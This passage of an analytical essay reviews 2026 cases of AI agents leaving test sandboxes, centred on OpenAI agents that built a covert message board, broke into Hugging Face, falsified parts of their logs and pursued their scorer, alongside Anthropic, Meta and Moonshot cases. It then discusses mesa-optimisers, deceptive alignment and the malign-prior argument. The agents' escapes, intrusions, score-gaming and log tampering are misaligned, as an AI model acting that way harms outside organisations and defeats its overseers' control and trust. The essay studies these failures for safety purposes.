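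OpenAI disclosed two cases on consecutive days in July. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that the company had taken offline. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Reuters covered the next two cases. The Star ran one story as *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and DealStreetAsia ran the other as *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*.

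| Disclosed in 2026 | System | Task | Intended limit | What it reached | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | A security exercise | A sandbox | Email to a researcher outside | Testers had asked it to escape, according to Mowshowitz |
| 20 July | An unreleased long-running model (OpenAI) | Improving a public AI training benchmark | No outside access; results to go only to an internal chat | A public code-sharing site | OpenAI points to the model's persistence |
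| 21 July | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model (OpenAI) | ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark | No internet, apart from a service for installing software | Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own | OpenAI says the models fixated on passing the test |
| 30 July | Three Claude models (Anthropic) | Capture the flag | No internet, according to the prompt | Systems of three organisations | Anthropic calls it mainly an operational failure |
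| Early August | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | A cybersecurity evaluation | No internet | An unnamed organisation's systems | Meta blames a contractor's misconfiguration, The Star reports |
| Later | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | A test of defensive cybersecurity skills | A sandbox from the UK's AI Security Institute | Information outside the test | The research firm Frontier Security, not Moonshot, disclosed it, DealStreetAsia reports |

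### What the headlines call an escape

News reports called nearly all of these escapes, but the sandboxes failed in different ways.

The model that OpenAI took offline did get past a working limit. OpenAI had set it to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had instructions to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions are to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then made the submission. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

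Anthropic's models could reach the internet without getting past any restriction. Irregular, a firm that runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers, had connected the test machines to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic, although the prompt described the test as a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In four of them, the made-up target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's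 application.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs and carried on, twice reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic sees this as consistent with improvement but warns against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases.

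Meta had used the same contractor and confirmed its case to Fortune (2026). In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described a model that gained unauthorised internet access and hacked a third party on its own. Irregular told Reuters that the case involved the same fault Anthropic had just disclosed, and no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Meta said the model had exploited a security flaw in somebody else's service, so it did hack an outside system, though it did not have to escape a sandbox to do so.

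Kimi K3 is harder to classify because reports of the incident differ. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports that the model broke out of the sandbox but did not go on to hack anyone. The news site OODA Loop reports a faulty configuration, which would put the incident with the Anthropic and Meta cases.

Agents can also use a permitted tool in ways its designers never considered. OpenAI's sandboxes gave agents an internal service for installing software packages. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents for it. Others found the notes and added their own, until the service was working as a message board. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents built this first board with access the company had given them, without exploiting any flaw. In Lampson's terms, the board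 was a storage channel. OpenAI could have closed it only by withdrawing the service or by hiding each agent's activity from the others.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest case grew out of such a message board. In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, describes its 898 tasks as drawn from real flaws in popular programs. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking because it wanted to know the upper limit of its models' abilities in order to choose suitable safeguards.

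OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the evaluations also lacked the standing instructions and review software that restrain OpenAI's public products. Nor did they have the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do, though OpenAI was using these on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had less reason to leave off the monitors than the classifiers, because a monitor that only reads and raises an alarm doesn't lower a model's score.

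OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity brought the service down. The leaders handling the outage did not realize that the agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI repaired the service, which incidentally wiped the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, agents had built another board and were again reaching the internet, through a flaw previously unknown to both OpenAI and the service's maker.

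METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what followed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, did the work with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

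Many of these agents were given impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether an agent had obtained its flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so an agent could have submitted the flag and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways to make a false solution look genuine, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to try to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI says they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

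METR's evidence shows that the agents wanted to learn about or access the scorer as well as steal answers. Its analysis software sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. When the software picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Early reports had described the motive as stealing answers, and Booth wrote that the stolen information had helped the models score higher.

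This goes beyond the reward hacking of evolved programs, which exploited their real scorer, because these agents acted on a mistaken theory of how they were scored. Even if designers removed every flaw from the scorer, agents might still attack other systems to get around a check that doesn't exist.

The box also failed several requirements that Babcock and colleagues had listed ten years earlier. It had unintended channels, and its tests were not isolated from one another. Agents using a different model later recovered material that earlier agents had left behind, which a secure reset would have removed. The logs were also unreliable: METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though all the examples it saw were small trials. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, but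 this is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs METR found in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Others used customers' accounts on other online services. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator control of a research cluster there. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

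Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how software that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged it. The company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own computers. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, reported the attack to law enforcement, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

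The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July and was about activity inside its own network. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack.

OpenAI stopped the evaluation, locked away the research model, and paused reinforcement learning (the training stage that rewards successful attempts) on the latest models it was preparing for release. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or evaluation. It expects staff to pause a run after a severe alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

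### Why did the agents do it?

In its first announcement, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and willing to go to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. Much of the later evidence fits this description. METR found that agents often wrote about deceiving the automated scorer and evading security software, but very rarely about hiding from people. Nathaniel Jones of the security firm Darktrace argues in TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* that the models needed no malicious intent, because a legitimate goal was enough to lead them to an illegitimate method.

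The word "narrow" is harder to reconcile with how the agents treated one another. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn about the scorer. Recruiter agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One that agreed reasoned that its own chances were already poor and that the information was valuable to many. An agent interested only in its own score would have had no reason to volunteer. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents on shared tasks, and they may have extended that habit to strangers on the message board.

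Another possibility is that the agents understood the limits and disregarded them. Mowshowitz had drawn this conclusion from the speedrun case, writing that "Goals are trumping instructions". The Hugging Face transcripts contain direct evidence for it. The ExploitGym prompt included an instruction to use only the specified vulnerability. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often described their actions as unintended, and found none that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. A few refused. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

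Both readings can be true, since an agent can chase a score and know that it is breaking a rule, but they suggest different remedies. After the speedrun case, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained them to do better. Mowshowitz found it hard to believe that the model had forgotten it was not supposed to leave its sandbox. A later OpenAI experiment gives some support to reminders. It tested how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. The results are preliminary and do not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software, but they suggest that models that override a limit in one setting may mostly respect it in another.

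Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, gave Booth a more ordinary explanation. She said that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that one that connects to a package service was never sealed. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. Anthropic similarly considers its own incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure.

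Bad engineering explains how the agents got out, and the warnings OpenAI missed support that explanation, but it doesn't explain what the agents did next. Plenty of software runs in badly configured sandboxes without breaking into another company. Anthropic's explanation is convincing for models that believed they were in a simulation, but less so for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that a system was real. It is also unclear whether better engineering would be enough for more capable systems. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch its sandboxes, but that it is "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do".

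Some people dismissed the disclosures as advertising. Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told TechRadar that Anthropic's disclosure looked like an unimpressive marketing move. Willison responded to similar claims about OpenAI by saying that Hugging Face would have to be part of the conspiracy too. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before anyone named OpenAI.

### What training had rewarded

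The research model had shown some of this behaviour before July. OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models' work and found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. One agent was asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it into its submission and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time from there and was also rewarded.

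Some of the tasks that encouraged escape attempts were broken by accident. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but its sandbox had no internet access. After trying for a long time, it attacked the package service to try to get out. The attack failed, but reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour precedes a reward, so a successful attempt would have made the next one more likely. OpenAI also found that the rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant during one run, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

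These trends come from the records of models that were changing in many ways at once, so they can't show how much of the July behaviour came from those rewards. The timing suggests that training contributed, since OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. But training was not the only influence, because an agent was more likely to end up on the message board the longer OpenAI let it reason about its ExploitGym task.

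OpenAI is now making wider use of training graders that assess how a model did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward the model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

### The cases nobody counted

Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from organisations that chose to disclose them. Booth reports that laws in California and New York require a developer to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to report this one. Willison (2026) notes that Google knew in July that its Gemini model had got into real companies' systems, but did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal asked. Google's reason was that the model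 had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified a company as real. Willison also cites a report that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May and that OpenAI did not disclose the attack.

Victims can't be relied on to notice a break-in. Claude broke into three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the end of July, and neither had noticed.

The cases are also less independent than they look. Anthropic's and Meta's arose from the same fault at the same contractor. The news site Forkast reports a further case, involving two models that also appear in the incidents above. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol invented online identities and tried to manipulate developers into approving malicious code. The timing of the disclosures is linked too, because OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic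 to search its records. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and the disclosures clustered in July and August partly because that was when people began to look.

To estimate how often agents do this, we need to know how many runs ended without trouble. Anthropic's six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but four of the six came from a single exercise with an unlucky choice of name, and a different set of exercises could have produced a very different rate. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 used the message board. Those agents recruited one another, so we can infer little from their number about what one agent would do alone.

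Even the best-documented case rests on evidence that is hard to check. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and agreed on their questions with the company. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential material from the published version. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, read most of them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

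## Can a search create an optimiser that works against it?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a score that OpenAI had set, even if they misunderstood how the scorer worked. In principle, a search process can also produce a system that pursues a goal nobody set. An inner optimiser is an optimiser among a search's candidates that survives because it scores well, whatever its own goal is. If that goal differs from the score, the search has made the system better at pursuing something else.

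*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the usual vocabulary. It calls an inner optimiser a "mesa-optimizer", and gives *mesa* as Greek for "below" and so the opposite of *meta*. It defines an optimiser by its internal process, which is a search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that rate highly by an objective the system represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Image classifiers generally aren't optimisers either, because training has tuned them to give correct labels and they run no search of their own. A network that predicted the results of several plans and picked the best would be an optimiser. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

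Suppose a developer trains an agent to find its way through mazes and rewards it for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either. If the developer later puts the second agent in mazes with blue doors and some red objects, it will navigate competently to the red objects instead of the doors. Repairing the scorer, which fixed many of the evolved exploits, would not help here, because the score already rewards what the developer wanted. Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate outer alignment, which means getting the score to match what the designers want, from inner alignment, which means getting the system's own goal to match the score.

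Unlike the agent that aims for red things, a more capable inner optimiser might resist its training. In what the paper calls deceptive alignment, it would understand the score and pursue it only as a means to its own goal, for example because a low score would lead training to change that goal. It would behave well for as long as that reason lasted. Ofria's digital organisms got past their test through selection alone, whereas a deceptive inner optimiser could work out what the test was for.

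### When a search would favour one

Whether an inner optimiser is worth having depends on the task. Nobody needs one for noughts and crosses, which a few fixed rules can play perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model of why varied tasks are different. Suppose a task comes in N versions, each needing a completely separate strategy, and the search has P bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the remaining options. If it spends everything on tuning strategies in advance, each version gets P/N. Alternatively, it can spend f(x) bits on building a candidate that does x bits of optimising for itself whenever it meets a new version. Each version then gets

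(P − f(x))/N + x

The search has to divide its tuning among all N versions, but the candidate can put its whole effort into the one it faces. The paper doesn't specify f, but suppose P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². With two versions, the best choice is x = 1, and the inner optimiser raises the total for each version from 5,000 bits to only 5,000.5. With 100 versions, the best choice is x = 50, which gives 125 bits instead of 100. With 200 versions, the best choice is to put the search's entire budget into the inner optimiser, which doubles the total from 50 bits to 100.

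A preference for short programs also makes a search more likely to produce an optimiser. A list of every turn in one long maze takes up a lot of space, whereas a general method for solving mazes is fairly compact. The search may therefore produce a general maze solver even if it only trains on one maze. Tasks that involve people may also make an optimiser more likely, because people plan, and a system that can model planning already has most of what it needs to plan.

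Other features of the search make inner optimisers less likely. A limit on running time favours quick, ready-made rules over searching afresh each time. Hubinger and colleagues speculatively conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be an inner optimiser. Training also moves in small steps, and half a planning algorithm may not raise the score at all, so a search can miss an excellent inner optimiser. The formula above leaves this out, and Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

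An article on the alignment wiki Arbital had earlier used the name "daemon" for an optimiser that emerges in this way. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* gives four conditions, at least one of which should hold wherever anyone applies optimisation pressure:

1. The pressure is too weak to create a daemon, and the developers know this reliably.
2. The thing under optimisation isn't general enough to contain a daemon, however hard anyone optimises it. Arbital's example is a three-layer network without loops and with fewer than a trillion neurons.
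3. The AI doing the optimising understands the problem well enough to avoid creating anything outside itself that reasons.
4. The AI creates only reasoning systems that share all its goals and safety properties, including its shutdown button.

The last two conditions require an AI that is already sophisticated and safe, so they can't help a developer who is training the first such system with an ordinary algorithm that understands nothing. According to Arbital, the pressure in the systems of its time seemed too weak to produce a daemon, but nobody knew this reliably. Restricting the candidates is the only condition a developer could hope to check before starting, but it gives up much of the generality that makes the system worth building. Hubinger and colleagues suggest the milder restriction of training many narrow systems that together do the work of a general one. Arbital also warns against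 merely banning a known type of daemon, since the search may then find the nearest type that the ban doesn't cover, much as Krcah's search did when the scoring rule for jumping creatures changed.

### Natural selection and the human brain

Both accounts use human evolution as their example. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms that leave more copies of their genes. It mostly produces fixed responses, such as those of plants, but it also produced the human brain, which can plan. The goals of early human brains served reproduction fairly well, or selection would not have kept them. According to Arbital, brains then began to share ideas, their abilities grew very fast, and their surroundings changed so much that their goals no longer matched reproduction as they had before. Some people now decide not to have children, and they usually succeed.

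The example shows that a search with no foresight can produce a planner whose goals differ from the score. Hubinger and colleagues claim little more for it. In a footnote, they call it an evocative analogy that they don't expect to survive intense scrutiny. They also note that natural selection changes DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, whereas training sets a network's individual weights directly. The indirect route favours compact general methods such as planning, and training lacks that particular pressure.

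*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes a broader objection. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did on an evolutionary timescale. In each generation, animals together perform many billions of steps of learning, then die, and nearly everything they learned is lost. Selection then slightly shifts the balance of inherited traits. Human abilities took off when culture let people keep some of what earlier generations had learned. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives each generation, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers don't run an outer process like selection over learners that start from nothing and disappear after one outer step. Pope argues that AI therefore couldn't make a similar leap by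 starting to keep learning that was previously lost.

This is a strong objection to using the human case to predict a sudden leap. It also weakens the analogy for goals, because it shows how loosely evolution supervised the brain. Natural selection could not examine what an animal wanted or correct it during the animal's lifetime. A training algorithm adjusts the network repeatedly, and developers can inspect the network's behaviour and change how it is scored along the way.

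Some training supervises the network less closely, however. A reinforcement learning agent may work for hours before it receives a single reward, and a language model may write many pages of reasoning before it gives an answer that somebody marks. This is a little more like evolution, which selects animals by how many offspring they leave over a lifetime. But the network keeps its weights from one attempt to the next, and developers can score the reasoning itself, whereas a genome has no record of what an animal saw or thought. Close supervision doesn't solve the problem in the maze. Training there adjusts the agent very closely and still can't separate doors from red things, because no reward depends on the difference.

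### The universal prior

Training may fail to find an inner optimiser because it moves in small steps, or because the network is too small to contain one. Theorists have therefore asked what would happen if a predictor had neither limit and could consider every possible program. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described such a predictor in 1964.

A prior is the weight a reasoner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. In Solomonoff's scheme the hypotheses are programs for some fixed computer, and the data is a string of zeros and ones, such as the output of a camera. Each program that outputs the data gets a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. The total weight of a string x is

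W(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and l(p) is the length of p. A ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves it. To predict the next bit, the predictor compares the total weight of the programs that continue with a 1 to that of the programs that continue with a 0. A program that outputs a wrong bit drops out for good.

This amounts to the most thorough search possible. It checks which programs fit the data and uses length to choose among them. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that proponents of Solomonoff prediction see the result as an objective and universal starting point for scientific reasoning, and perhaps for AI.

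The number of errors the predictor can make is also limited. If some program of k bits outputs the data correctly, the total weight of the data never falls below 2⁻ᵏ. Whenever the predictor gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, that total falls by at least half, so this can happen at most k times, however long the data goes on. If a 1,000-bit program describes the camera's output, the predictor will be that wrong at most 1,000 times.

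### Christiano's argument

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this prior is "malign", meaning that agents with goals of their own may control its predictions when the predictions matter most. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten later posts, from 2018 to 2025, on the argument and its variations. It goes roughly like this:

1. Some people use the universal prior to predict a stream of data, perhaps from a camera, and base important decisions on the predictions.
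2. The program they would like to win simulates our universe and reads off what the camera sees. The laws of physics may be short, but the program also has to say which planet, which camera and how the picture becomes bits.
3. Other short programs simulate other universes. Because the prior takes no account of running time, such a program can run until intelligent life evolves and spreads.
4. Some of the inhabitants realise that a universe as simple as theirs has a large weight in the prior, and that somebody elsewhere may be using the prior to make decisions. They want to influence those decisions.
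5. They work out which parts of their universe a short program would be likely to read as its output. By simulating other universes, they also learn what important decision-makers are observing. They then write those observations in the places they have chosen.
6. A program that reads one of those places now predicts our camera correctly. It goes on doing so until a decision the inhabitants care about, when they write whatever will lead us to decide as they wish.

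The inhabitants of the other universe act on a guess about what we would compute, and they affect us only because we do compute it. No signal passes between the two universes. Stronger containment around the predictor would not help, because the harm arrives in the prediction its owners asked for.

Whether the plan works depends on how many bits each program needs. Suppose, using invented figures, that the intended program needs 1,000 bits and the rival needs 900 in total, made up as follows:

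| What the program must specify | Intended program | Rival program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics and starting conditions | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Where to read the output | 600 bits, to find our camera | 100 bits, to find the inhabitants' message |
| Which data the inhabitants copy, and when they stop | Nothing | 400 bits |
| Total | 1,000 bits | 900 bits |

The rival has 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ ÷ 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times the weight of the intended program. More data doesn't help, because both programs have matched every bit so far. When their outputs first differ, the predictor will assign almost all its probability to whatever the inhabitants have written.

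The result depends entirely on the assumption that the rival takes 900 bits in total to specify. The inhabitants' intelligence adds no bits, because it develops from their laws of physics. Everything else they do adds bits, including any choice they were unlikely to make. If only one such civilisation in a million would attempt this, the rival needs another 20 bits. It would still win with a lead of 100 bits, but not with a lead of 15. And if the inhabitants need the same 600 bits as the intended program to pick out our camera, the rival's total rises to 1,100 bits and the intended program wins by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ instead.

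Christiano thinks the inhabitants need fewer bits to pick out our camera than the intended program does. The intended program has to pick it out from everything in the universe that could produce a string of bits, and nothing in physics distinguishes the important cameras. The inhabitants consider only data that somebody will use for an important decision. If one string in a quadrillion qualifies, they need about 50 fewer bits because they can ignore the rest.

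An honest program could take the same short cut by specifying "data that important decisions depend on", with no inhabitants who could betray anyone. Christiano replies that this program would need to describe the prior itself, and that doing so takes a much longer description than the simplest universe in which life evolves. Neither side has written out the programs to compare their lengths.

### Can the inhabitants find us?

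The inhabitants of a simulated universe can't see its output. The rule that decides what the program prints is separate from the rules that run their world, so they can't learn from observation whether anyone is reading a particular place, or whether a mark there prints as a one or a zero. They also get no feedback. On this view, they would be using resources on a guess they couldn't improve, however intelligent they were.

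The usual reply is that they only have to be a likelier source of the data than an ordinary camera, which is also an arbitrary object in an arbitrary spot. They can do this without finding the right place, by writing the same message in many places and many codes and concentrating on the places that are easiest to describe. I think this answers the point about location reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why a civilisation would bother.

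Solomonoff's guarantee limits the total error from false predictions, but not when the errors occur. In the example, a false prediction backed by a lead of 2¹⁰⁰ uses up about 100 of the 1,000 bits, so the inhabitants could make about ten such predictions at times they choose. The guarantee also applies only if some program could generate the data. When people act on the universal prior's predictions, events in their world depend on those predictions, and no program can generate such a world.

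Cole Wyeth, a long-standing sceptic, was partly persuaded by the argument after talking to other researchers at a conference. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes once believing that the universal prior was simply a good way to reason. On that view, if the prior gives weight to the idea that we live in somebody's simulation, then so should we, and no attack has taken place. Wyeth now thinks the prior contains a real mistake. Its programs describe a string of data without assuming that the string belongs to an observer, so the data might have come from the inside of a star. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it. The intended program needs bits to specify this, whereas in a universe that intelligent life has filled, it takes few bits to refer to intelligent observers. An attacker could exploit that difference.

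Wyeth also quotes a version by Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, in which the attackers' universe has the same laws as ours and differs only in its starting conditions. The attackers build a trillion replicas of our planet and interfere in them at crucial moments. Each replica takes about as many bits to specify as the original, so together they outweigh it a trillion to one, an advantage of about 40 bits. The attack works only if civilisations like ours are fairly likely to grow into civilisations like theirs.

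Wyeth lists several considerable obstacles that remain. The attackers' universe must be simple and must evolve intelligent life fairly early, because a very late date takes many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, have a lot of spare computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rival attackers whom they can't easily predict. They must also interfere at moments that have short descriptions. Fewer than 2ᵏ moments have descriptions shorter than k bits, so if no interference occurs, the probability the predictor assigns to it should gradually fall toward zero. This happens slowly, because even the trillionth moment takes only about 40 bits to number. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and isn't sure whether the question matters for AI at all.

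### A prior that nobody can compute

No computer can calculate the universal prior. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* concludes that no scientist or AI system could use it, and adds that its weights depend on the computer chosen to measure the programs. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, so the 100-bit lead in the example could become a deficit on a different machine.

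The attackers can't compute the prior either, because their universe runs on an ordinary program, so they can't simulate anyone who is using it. They could at most look for people using an approximation. But any approximation that finishes in a reasonable time has to favour fast programs, and a program that works through the history of an entire universe is extremely slow. So although the attackers can influence the true prior, which nobody uses, they have little influence on the approximations someone might use.

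I think this is the most serious objection. Defenders answer that the attackers don't need an exact simulation, just as an adviser can often guess which arguments will sway a government without building a copy of it. That may be so, but for the argument to work, the attackers must reproduce a long stream of our data without a mistake, and nobody has shown that guesswork would be accurate enough.

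A direct remedy is to penalise programs for their running time. The speed prior, for example, adds the logarithm of the time to the length. A program that runs for 10¹⁰⁰ steps then gets a penalty of about 332 bits, more than three times the rival's lead. A full simulation of our own universe would get a similar penalty, so the likely winner is some quick approximation of the kind that scientists use. A commenter under Wyeth's post suggests something similar, with a fixed limit on both length and running time. This keeps a form of Solomonoff's guarantee and can run on a real computer. Another commenter objects that such a search might still settle on an efficient predictor with goals, which could wait any length of time before making a false prediction. Inner optimisers could therefore arise without any need for other universes. The disagreement is over whether the limits make them rare. The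 conjecture about smallest circuits would help to settle this, but it has always been speculative.

The argument may not need the universal prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, replaces it with a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity asks the oracle which choice the President will approve of in ten years: going to war with some aliens or giving in to them. Ordinary calculation favours war. But the oracle reasons that simulations of an oracle facing a momentous question are easy to run and may outnumber the real case by millions to one. It estimates that the simulators probably have values closer to the aliens' and would reward surrender by showing a contented President. So it predicts that surrender will turn out better.

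Matolcsi argues that people asked the oracle for the wrong thing. A decision in the real world affects vastly more than the same decision in a brief simulation, so people should weight outcomes by how much depends on them, which means mostly acting as though their world is real. This version of the argument is easier to follow than the one with bits, but it still depends on an oracle that takes such reasoning seriously. Matolcsi admits that probably none of this will matter in practice in the near future.

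### From programs to neural networks

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data, and the training method favours some over others, so trained networks have something like a prior. Christiano argues in *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a network implicitly uses the "wrong" prior, which makes networks need more data and generalise in ways that people wouldn't endorse. He regards this as an alignment problem.

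The part of the theory that carries over most clearly is that when two candidates agree on all the data so far, the bias of the search determines which one is selected. Hubinger and colleagues expect almost every training method to have some bias towards simplicity. If a network with the wrong goal is simpler than one with the right goal, more data of the same kind won't correct it. The agent in the maze is an example.

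A version of the simulation worry may also apply to language models used as predictors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a model that treats its data as coming from cameras, in a broad sense, with uncertainty about how the cameras work. It may then assign some probability to a future AI simulating the cameras and altering the simulation to change the model's predictions. This limits how strange a situation one can safely ask about. Suppose the model assigns a simulation a probability of one in a million, and somebody asks what would follow from an event that ordinarily has a one-in-a-trillion chance. If simulators would stage that event even one time in a hundred, the model should rate a simulation 10,000 times more likely than the ordinary explanation, and it will predict what simulators would do next.

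The rest of Christiano's argument depends on features that networks lack. A network does limited computation for each word it produces, so it cannot simulate a universe for long enough for life to evolve. Training follows one path through the possible weights and never compares all programs. No one has shown that training's bias is close enough to a preference for shorter programs for the bit-counting to apply, or found a trained network in which simulated outsiders control the predictions.

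Ordinary inner optimisers are a more practical concern. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues were certain that existing systems did not produce dangerous ones. The agents of 2026 plan over thousands of steps, so training can produce systems that select actions to serve a goal. It is harder to tell whether they do this by the kind of internal search the paper describes, and whether their goal is the score, something that correlated with the score in training, or a loose collection of habits. The paper gave two reasons to expect this difficulty: nobody has a precise general definition of an optimiser, and researchers can read only a little of what goes on inside a network.

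## Can a human gatekeeper be relied on?

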